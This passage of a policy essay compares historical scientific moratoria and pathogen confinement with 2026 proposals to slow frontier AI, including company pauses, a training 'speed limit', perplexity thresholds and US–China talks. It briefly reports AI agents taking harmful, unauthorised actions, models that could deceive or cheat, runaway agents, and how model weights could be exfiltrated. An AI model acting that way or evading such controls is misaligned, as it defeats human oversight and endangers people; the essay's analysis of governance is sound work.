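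The technique, which joins DNA from different organisms, soon became more powerful. In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria, which copied it. Scientists could now hope to clone almost any gene, including dangerous ones. The US National Academy of Sciences convened a panel under Berg, and in July 1974 its members published a letter asking their colleagues to pause two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria drug resistance that their species did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. According to Vermeer, Berg later wrote that university and industrial laboratories all observed the pause, but Berg had led the effort and was not a neutral judge of it.

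About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. Scientists dominated the meeting, but it included lawyers, journalists, officials and a Soviet delegation. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out two subjects at the start: the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. Yi reports that the organisers considered inviting the biologist Ethan Signer, who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research, but decided against it. Critics have reasonably called these choices exclusionary. They probably also made agreement easier, because the participants had to settle only how to prevent accidents.

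They agreed that most research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment:

| Level of risk | Main precautions, each level adding to the last |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
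| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; access for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure lower than outside; bacteria and plasmids with an impaired ability to multiply elsewhere |
| High | Air locks; treated exhaust air and waste; a shower at every exit; bacteria and plasmids that rigorous tests show can grow only in the laboratory |

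Berg and colleagues thought that the weakened organisms contributed most to safety, since they would probably die outside the laboratory. They wanted a few experiments deferred because no available containment was good enough. These experiments were cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make harmful products.

*Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper on genome editing, quotes the Asilomar participant Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could find out the real danger without experimenting and taking at least a minimum of risk. AI developers face the same problem. The levels addressed it by letting researchers learn about the danger under strict conditions. Berg and colleagues said from the start that the rules should be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved.

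The agreement had no legal force until July 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, published guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow. Privately funded laboratories did not have to follow them, and bills in Congress to extend the rules to industry failed. The agreement was already under commercial pressure. Cohen and Boyer had signed the 1974 letter, and four months later Stanford applied for a patent on their methods. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. Yi notes that a university team in San Francisco broke the rules during the race to clone the insulin gene that followed.

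Recombinant DNA research caused no disaster, and the NIH gradually relaxed its guidelines. It revised them in December 1978 (Fredrickson, *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). That month, the committee that reviewed changes gained fourteen members, six of whom were not biologists (Congressional Research Service, 1982). In January 1980, the NIH lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with K-12, the *E. coli* strain used in about 80% of studies. It relaxed the guidelines further in the early 1980s. The episode probably delayed the research by two or three years at most.

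Asilomar is the standard example of scientists restraining themselves, and it deserves some of its reputation. But the original pause stopped a short list of experiments for only seven months, and everyone expected the work to resume.

### Edited embryos: a ban that one scientist broke

By 2013 researchers had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a precise tool for editing genes. It could change the DNA of a human embryo, and the resulting person would pass the change on to any children. Scientists quickly called for a moratorium on births from edited embryos until they had agreed whether and how embryo editing could be safe and ethical.

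In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to make the children resistant to HIV. The editing violated Chinese ministry regulations, and he later received a three-year prison sentence. Vermeer calls the case a failure of governance, especially because other researchers had known about the project and had not stopped it.

The breach did not lead to a stronger agreement. In 2019 a group of scientists proposed that countries voluntarily refuse to approve any clinical use of heritable editing. This time many leading scientists objected that a moratorium was unnecessary and unhelpful. A 2020 report by the American and British academies and a 2021 report by the World Health Organization both proposed forms of oversight, with criteria that a clinical trial would have to meet, but neither strictly recommended a moratorium. Vermeer thinks agreement was harder than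 at Asilomar because the question was ethical as well as technical, more people had a stake in the answer, and more money was involved.

In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations tried to strengthen the ban by calling for a ten-year international moratorium. But later that year Preventive, an American start-up, announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. American law stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering a trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so a company that wanted to run one would have to find a more permissive country. A few such countries are enough to undermine this kind of ban.

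### Mirror bacteria: a decision before the technology exists

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left- and right-handed. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 thirty-eight scientists argued in *Science* against doing so. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. The viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably couldn't attack it either.

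The group thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. One of its members, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. The group asked other scientists to give up that goal and funders not to pay for it. It did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting medicines.

During 2025, researchers discussed the warning at meetings in Asilomar, Paris and Manchester. They disagreed largely about how early to stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could help make useful drugs, but building one would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Scientists who want a wide safety margin would forbid it, while others think a ban would give up too much. At the time, the restriction depended on promises from scientists and funders, and no treaty enforced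 it.

This is the most encouraging of the three cases in one respect, because specialists acted years before anyone could do the damage. But it is also the least tested, because hardly anyone currently makes a living from trying to build mirror bacteria. The restriction will be harder to keep if the remaining steps become cheap.

### Who made the decision bind

In each case, people who understood the work raised the alarm and warned against particular experiments, so scientists could follow the warning without settling every argument about the technology. But their agreement constrained unwilling scientists only when someone with money or legal power backed it, as the NIH did through its grants and China did through its courts.

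Governments have had less success restricting a technology when researchers in the field did not agree to the limits. Vermeer describes American controls on encryption, the software that scrambles messages. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) feared that strong encryption would spread abroad and make spying harder. It tried and failed to get the government's science funder to stop paying for the research. After its warning about a scientific symposium caused a public row, the NSA began talking openly with academics in 1979, and the two sides agreed on when a security review was legitimate.

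That agreement weakened as banks and online businesses came to need encryption. The government kept its export restrictions, but American software firms lost customers to foreign competitors, and determined users got strong encryption anyway. A National Academies report criticized the restrictions in 1996, and they were largely gone within a few years. They had also encouraged engineers to build deliberately weak encryption into technical standards, which left security holes that experts were still finding in 2023. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any AI policy that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights.

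### Where frontier AI falls

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable editing | Mirror bacteria | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could break the restriction | A small research community | Many laboratories and clinics | A few specialist groups, for now | A few developers, with others months behind |
| Cost of abstaining | A short delay | Some medical benefit and profit | Very little so far | Large revenues and military advantage |
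| Prohibited line | A list of experiments | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | A living mirror cell; earlier steps disputed | Disputed |
| Visibility of a breach | Mostly to colleagues | To colleagues, then through a birth | Mostly to colleagues | Better for large training runs than for copied weights |
| Harm from one breach | Unknown at first, apparently small | Mainly the edited people and their descendants | Possibly worldwide | From minor to possibly worldwide |

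An agreement to restrict AI would seem to need fairly few parties. Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology because both require extremely advanced expertise and technology, a barrier he doesn't find in genetic engineering. But he saw no consensus about AI's risks like that of the biologists in 1974, a small community that broadly agreed its work carried real risks. He notes that AI developers, including many who had signed a public call for a moratorium in 2023, promptly ignored it. Vermeer wrote before the incidents of 2026, and he thought a shocking enough incident might change the outcome. Even then, he thought a pause would need organisations that the different sides trusted to turn their concern into rules, as the National Academy of Sciences did for biologists.

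AI differs most from the biological cases in how much people would give up by abstaining. Maas says in the Verfassungsblog essay that restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to build, the payoff was uncertain, and nothing along the way was profitable. AI developers can sell each intermediate model and use the income to train the next. AI also has military uses, which puts it with nuclear technology and encryption in Vermeer's comparison. He classifies the genetic engineering of the Asilomar period as having no such dual use. Unlike the participants at Asilomar, negotiators on frontier AI could not set military questions aside and still reach a useful agreement.

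Dangerous AI work is also harder to identify in advance. At Asilomar, scientists could assign an experiment to a risk level before anyone performed it, because they knew which organism the DNA came from and what the gene was likely to do. A developer usually finds out what a new model can do by training and testing it, so a rule about dangerous capabilities would often apply only after the dangerous model existed. A limit on training compute would avoid this problem, but stopping at an earlier step also forbids some harmless and valuable work, as in the dispute over mirror ribosomes, and for AI it could forbid a great deal.

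A breach of an AI agreement would be hard to see from outside. AI Impacts points out that a nuclear plant under construction is obvious, but a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Vermeer argues that successful controls have mainly targeted physical things. Governments track uranium and weapons tests far better than they protect nuclear secrets, and a leaked secret cannot be recovered. Chips could be controlled in the way uranium is, at least while frontier training needs large numbers of specialised ones. Vermeer doubts that effective control will be possible if ordinary computers become sufficient, and he suggests relying more on professional norms like those of geneticists. He Jiankui's case shows the weakness of those norms, since several colleagues knew about his work and the babies were born anyway.

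One breach could also do far more harm than He Jiankui's did. AI Impacts observes that the dangers of past technologies mostly grew with the amount in use, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. A country could tolerate some failures in its controls and still be much safer than without them. If a single powerful AI could endanger everyone, controls as successful as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate. Mirror bacteria may pose the same kind of danger, but people can currently avoid it while giving up almost nothing. Holding back frontier AI would mean giving up something that developers already sell and states want for their armies.

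## How far companies and governments have agreed to slow AI

Some AI developers held back in 2026, although no rule required their rivals to do the same. But in February Anthropic had withdrawn an unconditional promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A state in the two-state game reasons the same way when it expects the other state to build.

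Attitudes changed after a summer in which AI agents at several companies took harmful, unauthorised actions. A July letter by AI company employees was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and by September the head of Anthropic was using the phrase.

### Slowing down without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. He wrote that an early form of it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

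Amodei saw little sense in the pause that others had proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or cheat significantly, so researchers would have learned little from them. He thought an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that parts of the second were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

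Altman publicly agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and supported access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

Neither man wants to stop AI development. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a stop or pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

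The first reason is a strong argument against a pause by one company or one country. It is much weaker against an agreement that includes China and that each side can check, because then nobody pulls ahead. Its strength therefore depends on whether such an agreement is possible, and Amodei is cautious about that in his September essay. The second reason describes a real harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long pause would mean more deaths like his, though a short one would mean far fewer. The third reason is Amodei's main disagreement with people like Yudkowsky and Soares, because if they are right about superintelligence, nobody would be alive to enjoy the benefits.

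Describing a halt to AI as "infeasible" also fits awkwardly with the rest of Amodei's programme. Governments would need much the same things to slow AI as to stop it: a common measure of capability, inspectors inside companies and the legal power to block a model. Companies would lose less from a slowdown because they could still sell better models each year, so they are more likely to accept it.

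### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that this had "a real competitive cost" and complained that OpenAI increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. This is the same problem of trust as in the two-state game, and one company can't solve it by being careful.

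Anthropic announced its own delay on the same day, putting off pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks. Six weeks is half its lead if it is three months ahead of its nearest American rival. It also held back one frontier model from full use inside the company and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and by its own count they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count doesn't show how many were serious.

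Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Scientific American had already noted that an earlier call by Anthropic for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics saw such announcements as business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, had spoken of a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the next model would have been ready for training in November anyway, but evaluators from METR, an AI safety nonprofit that began assessing Anthropic's practices in the autumn, might be able to.

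METR has found some evidence that the acceleration is real. At Anthropic's invitation, its researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. They believed that help from AI explained much of the increase.

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, closing at $106.45. The company had sold shares at $83 each on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and the price had fallen below that in the following week. One day's trading proves little about why the price rose. Investors may have thought that six weeks hardly mattered compared with years of expected profit, or that regulation would favour the leading companies. Still, the rise makes it harder for other executives to claim that shareholders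 would never tolerate a short delay.

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google might have been training its next model more slowly, since a release shows only that a model was finished, but it made no comparable sacrifice in public. According to VOA, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay on 22 November in which he doubted that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than themselves. Wang, a co-author of the 2025 paper that mentioned "Better dead than Red", urged researchers to leave what he called the default path, but his essay did not commit Meta to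 anything.

### Amodei's speed limit

In a June essay, Amodei had already called the usual policies of the time, such as transparency laws and chip export controls, "not enough". His November essay proposes a federal law built on five principles:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of the models they sell.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would have to test the models.
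3. Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first three would mostly produce information, and only the last two could directly slow anyone down. Under the fifth, a developer that failed to improve its safeguards would have to stop. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. This matters because states have so far led American regulation of AI, and some politicians in Washington want a federal law that would override state laws.

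The most original part is the speed limit, which would require a company that trains a frontier-advancing model to wait before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has begun with 14 days. Freedom Bunker reports that safety research is exempt and that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

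The comparison is a good one, because the wait has most effect when the process is running fast. Suppose that each model builds its successor, and that the work can't start until the wait is over. A company could then produce this many generations of models a year:

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
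| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

With a new generation of AI every 120 days, Anthropic's own rule would barely change the pace. If AI ever cut that to five days, the rule would reduce the number of generations from 73 a year to 19, which would still be far too many for people to study properly. A 90-day wait would limit the number to about four a year, however fast AI worked.

The real effect would be smaller than the table shows. A company could still get help from its previous model during the wait, and it could make bigger improvements in each generation. It could also label some capability research as safety research, since the same experiment often serves both. A government would therefore have to decide which models advance the frontier and which uses of them count. Anthropic can make these judgements about its own models, but a competitor has no reason to trust Anthropic's judgements.

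Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the plan would let officials shut down AI development and offers no way to keep those officials honest. He also argued that rules for frontier developers, who can afford large legal teams, let established companies write the terms and then keep others out. The second complaint seems weaker, because a small company that isn't near the frontier would escape such rules, though it might face them just as it began to compete. The first is more serious, because an agency able to block one company's training could favour another's, and a law would need some protection against that.

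### OpenAI's limit relative to people

The statement by Altman and Brockman instead proposes limits on how smart a superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a system that shared human values might be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold on the way, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The main test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model does.

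OpenAI wants to define these thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a passage contains N word-fragments, and the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the fragments that actually came next. Then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If the model gave every correct fragment a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. A better model gives the correct fragments higher probabilities and so has a lower perplexity.

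Perplexity is attractive as a basis for rules because a developer can measure it throughout training, and so could notice that a model was approaching a threshold before anyone had used it. But comparing perplexity between developers is hard, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted. One reason is that developers split text into fragments differently. If one model splits a passage into 100 fragments and gives each correct one a probability of 1 in 16, its perplexity is 16. If another splits the same passage into 200 fragments and gives each correct one a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4, even though both models have assigned the whole passage the same probability. Developers could correct for this by measuring perplexity per character instead of per fragment, provided they also agreed on which text to use.

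Pachocki's more troubling admission, reported in Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, is that perplexity misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within the limit and still become much more capable. Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds human ability, which is what OpenAI says it wants to limit. The company proposes using other evaluations as well. It has begun publishing its perplexity figures even though they could help competitors, but outsiders can't yet verify them because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

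The proposal also lacks most of the terms an agreement would need. Diario TI points out that it sets no first limit, names nobody to verify compliance, provides no penalty and gives governments no specific role. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Some of those details may follow, since Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Pachocki had asked developers on 22 November to agree on measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements needed at each threshold.

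Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure. The two companies agree that progress past certain points should depend on safety, but they disagree about who decides. OpenAI would rely on standards agreed between developers, while Amodei thinks self-regulation isn't enough and wants a law.

### Washington refuses to brake

President Trump has shown little interest in such a law. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November he called the technology "almost completely good", although he also said "we have to watch it". Treasury Secretary Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, according to a Reuters report on the news site AsiaOne.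 A government with this view has a reason to resist anything that slows its own companies, even when they ask for it.

The administration did accept a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Some of these companies had not joined any pause. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It concerns how the companies supervise themselves and does not limit what they build. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court will enforce it.

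Congress may become more willing to act. Republicans suffered setbacks in the November elections, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wrote that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. She is asking for far more than Amodei. Even Amodei's milder demand would be hard to enact while Trump is president, because any bill would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

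### Talks with China

Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. The briefing created no obligations, and the more practical diplomacy has been between the United States and China.

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in New York. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Bessent led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

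Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The incident channel could be useful even if they agree on nothing else. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if runaway AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in one country, the other government would have to persuade it that this was not a deliberate attack. There is no obvious way to do so now. The investor Stephen Wu adds that much depends on who answers the call and what counts as an incident, which might include a stolen model or a market crash.

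Such a channel deals with accidents but does little about the race that makes them more likely. At Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The presidents' understanding on military AI is just as vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have not explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. They would first have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much a human must do to approve one.

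*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, suggests that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to Amodei's first two principles, and neither country would have to reveal how far ahead or behind it was. But the dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could easily interrupt it. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the American chip rules of 16 November. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but he considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at a summit in Miami, with tariffs still to settle.

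### Who has to comply

| Step | Who has to comply | What happens if one developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Anthropic, until it changes its own rules | The other developer gains ground |
| White House Accord | Nobody, in law | It may lose some goodwill |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Nobody yet | The cautious developers fall behind |
| Amodei's proposed law | American developers, if Congress passes it | The government can block its models |
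| US–China dialogue | Nobody | The talks can continue, but they don't restrain it |
| American chip export rules | Exporters and those who rent out chips | The government can penalise it if it breaks them |

Of the measures listed, only the chip rules are now legally binding, and they limit what Chinese companies can obtain without restricting American developers. The June order against Anthropic's models was also binding, but it lasted less than three weeks.

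The voluntary steps still have some value. Anthropic's delay may have made its systems more secure whatever Google did, and companies that have tried evaluators and waiting periods will know more about how to write a workable rule. But Anthropic would have the strongest reason to end its wait early if a rival came close to recursive self-improvement, which is when waiting would matter most. Its February decision shows that it will rewrite a promise when the competition looks too close. OpenAI's shared standards would have the same weakness unless someone could punish a developer for ignoring them.

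A federal law would solve this among American companies, because the others would still be bound if Google or xAI refused, but it would not solve it for China. If each 90-day wait delayed the next American model by the full 90 days while Chinese developers carried on as before, the United States would lose its lead, which Amodei estimates at six to twelve months, after two to four generations. Export controls might slow China enough to prolong the lead, and any Chinese reliance on copying American models would also prolong it. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking an agreement with Beijing, but the controls give China a grievance in the talks meant to win its consent.

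## Confining a finished model to approved users and places

Delays and speed limits apply to models that companies have not yet built. For a dangerous model that already exists, the parties would have to agree where to keep it and who may use it. Governments have made this kind of agreement before. After the eradication of smallpox and then rinderpest, a cattle disease, they agreed to keep the remaining virus samples in a few guarded laboratories. Both arrangements are still in place.

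### Smallpox virus in two laboratories

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. The virus survived in laboratory freezers, and nobody knew how many laboratories had it. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in a history of the eradication campaign, describes how the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to find out. In 1975 it wrote to governments and to the directors of 823 virus laboratories, and searched the medical literature for evidence of other holders. Scientists had often treated the virus casually. In 1954 two researchers put a patient's scabs in an envelope in a laboratory cupboard and tested one a year to see whether the virus was still alive.

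In 1978 two people in Birmingham, England, caught smallpox in an outbreak linked to a laboratory. *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy* (Arita and Breman, 1979) warned that the virus stocks in at least twelve laboratories endangered eradication. By April 1979 eight laboratories in seven countries still had the virus, and WHO invited their scientists and officials to Geneva to discuss destroying or transferring it. By the end of 1983 all known stocks were in two places, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. The Russian collection is now at VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia.

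Rising safety standards probably helped persuade the others, because a university that rarely used its virus had little reason to build and test a laboratory that met them. WHO's experts had come to expect precautions much like those the Asilomar scientists set for their riskiest experiments. Building and testing such laboratories took more than three years in Atlanta and Moscow, where all research with live virus stopped in the meantime.

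WHO inspects both sites. A 2007 resolution of its governing body, the World Health Assembly, requires a visit every two years and public reports, according to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. Scientists may work with live virus only in the high-security laboratories at these two sites, and WHO must approve each project. After the latest visit to Atlanta, in spring 2026, WHO (2026) reported no problem that needed immediate correction. But the two-year schedule has slipped at VECTOR, where WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit between February 2019 and October 2023. The covid pandemic probably explains part of that gap. Inspectors returned in 2023 and 2025, while Russia was at war in Ukraine, so this kind of access can survive very bad relations between states.

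The original plan was to destroy the virus. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (1999) recounts that an expert committee recommended doing so by the end of 1993, then proposed June 1995, and that the Assembly later recommended June 1999. WHO asked its 191 member states for their views in 1998, and 74 of the 79 that replied wanted destruction. The committee was more divided in January 1999, when five members favoured destroying the stocks by June, two wanted to destroy them eventually and review the matter in five years, and two wanted to keep them, arguing that nobody should rule out future discoveries. Most of the others worried more about an escape.

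The World Health Assembly reaffirmed in 2011 that the remaining smallpox virus should be destroyed, but only after states had agreed on a date and scientists had finished the crucial research. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) shows how hard it is to finish that research. In 2018 most of WHO's advisers thought that vaccine developers needed live virus only for studies already approved. They disagreed about whether it was needed for diagnostic tests, and most thought that developers of antiviral drugs still needed it, particularly for a second drug that worked differently from the first. WHO reported that in 2024 member states wanted the research to continue, noting that it had helped against mpox, a related disease. These postponements, each made for a respectable reason, have preserved the virus for more than forty years. A confined AI model would have many more uses than smallpox virus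 does, so its keepers would find it even easier to justify keeping it.

In June 2014, sixteen old vials were found in an American facility, some labelled as smallpox and the others suspected of containing it. Six held live virus, and the samples included a previously unknown strain. WHO staff and other witnesses later watched the vials being destroyed. The United States had been one of the two approved holders of smallpox virus for three decades, but it had not known about these vials. They had apparently been forgotten, and even an honest government will leave a forgotten stock off the list it gives inspectors.

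Other holders were outside the system. Variolators in northern China, who inoculated people with material from smallpox sores, kept some of it in sealed jars with honey. They caused outbreaks there in the 1960s, the first about six years after the last reported cases, and WHO learned of this only in 1984. A state can also cheat. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after leaving for the United States that the programme had produced smallpox for use in weapons in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was an approved holder.

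### Rinderpest: fewer holders, and the last ones are the hardest

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) declared the world free of rinderpest in 2011. At that point, many more laboratories still held rinderpest virus than had held smallpox virus in 1979, the year before WHO confirmed that smallpox was gone.

| Virus | Year | Laboratories known to hold it |
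|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 1978 | At least 12 |
| | 1979 | 8, in 7 countries |
| | Since the 1980s | 2, in 2 countries |
| Rinderpest | 2011 | 44, in 35 countries |
| | 2013 | 28, in 23 countries |
| | 2021 | 14, in 12 countries |
| | 2024 | 12, of which 7 were approved facilities |

The rinderpest figures up to 2021 come from Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2022), in *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication*, and the latest figure comes from WOAH (2024). Thirty laboratories gave up their stocks in the first ten years and only two in the next three. Budke and colleagues report that two of the six unapproved institutes known to keep stockpiles had no plans to destroy or transfer them. Several directors did not know exactly what their institutes held. At one approved institute, workers found rinderpest in samples of a related virus, probably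 from contamination there in the late 1990s. No virus had escaped, and the institute destroyed the samples.

The conditions for holding rinderpest virus would suit a restricted AI facility fairly well. WOAH's *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026), a draft resolution, covers eight facilities in seven countries, including China, India and the United States. Each must keep and share an inventory, report every year, pay for its own inspections, and get permission from WOAH and FAO before doing research on the virus or shipping it. Each must also work towards reducing its stock until only material for vaccines is left. These steady reductions seem to have had more success than the deadlines for destroying all smallpox stocks, which states kept missing.

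According to WOAH, some scientists opposed destroying the virus because they would lose genetic data and intellectual property. The two organisations therefore offered to help laboratories record a virus's full genome before destroying it, and expected them to put the genome in a public database. This removed the scientists' main objection, but the genetic information remains available after the virus is destroyed.

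Guarding the remaining smallpox stocks will offer less protection once improvements in DNA synthesis mean a skilled laboratory can make the virus from its published sequence. In 2016, WHO's advisers learned that researchers had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch. WHO now forbids anyone to make live smallpox virus from DNA, and only the two repositories that store the virus may hold more than 20% of its genome. With an AI model, the information is the only thing to guard, and using it takes no skill at growing or building anything.

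### Why a model is harder to lock up

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so its owner won't notice anything missing. Someone who controls the computer may also be able to erase the record of the copying. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the weights of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending a terabyte over a one-gigabit connection, which an office might have, takes a little over two hours.

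A developer can slow the theft of a model by limiting how fast data can leave its network. At one gigabyte an hour, a terabyte would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and somebody might notice in that time. But thieves don't need a perfect copy, and Barnett cites a 2026 paper on how aggressive compression would help them. If they could shrink the file to a tenth of its size, they would need only about four days. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying the model out on a drive.

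Anyone who has the model file can run it on very little hardware. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but runs on a cluster of only a few. If a copy needs eight chips, which fit in one server, the 100,000 chips that trained the model could run 12,500 copies, and a thief would need less than a thousandth of even the smaller training cluster to run one. Inspectors can look for the huge building and enormous power supply that an illegal training run needs, but an illegal copy in use might be on a single server. This is why Barnett, who wants governments to be able to halt AI development, thinks it would be far cheaper never to train a dangerous model than to contain one.

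He worries most about models that can do AI research. A group that stole one could use it to look for more efficient methods without doing its own large training run. The stolen model would then also weaken the limits on training.

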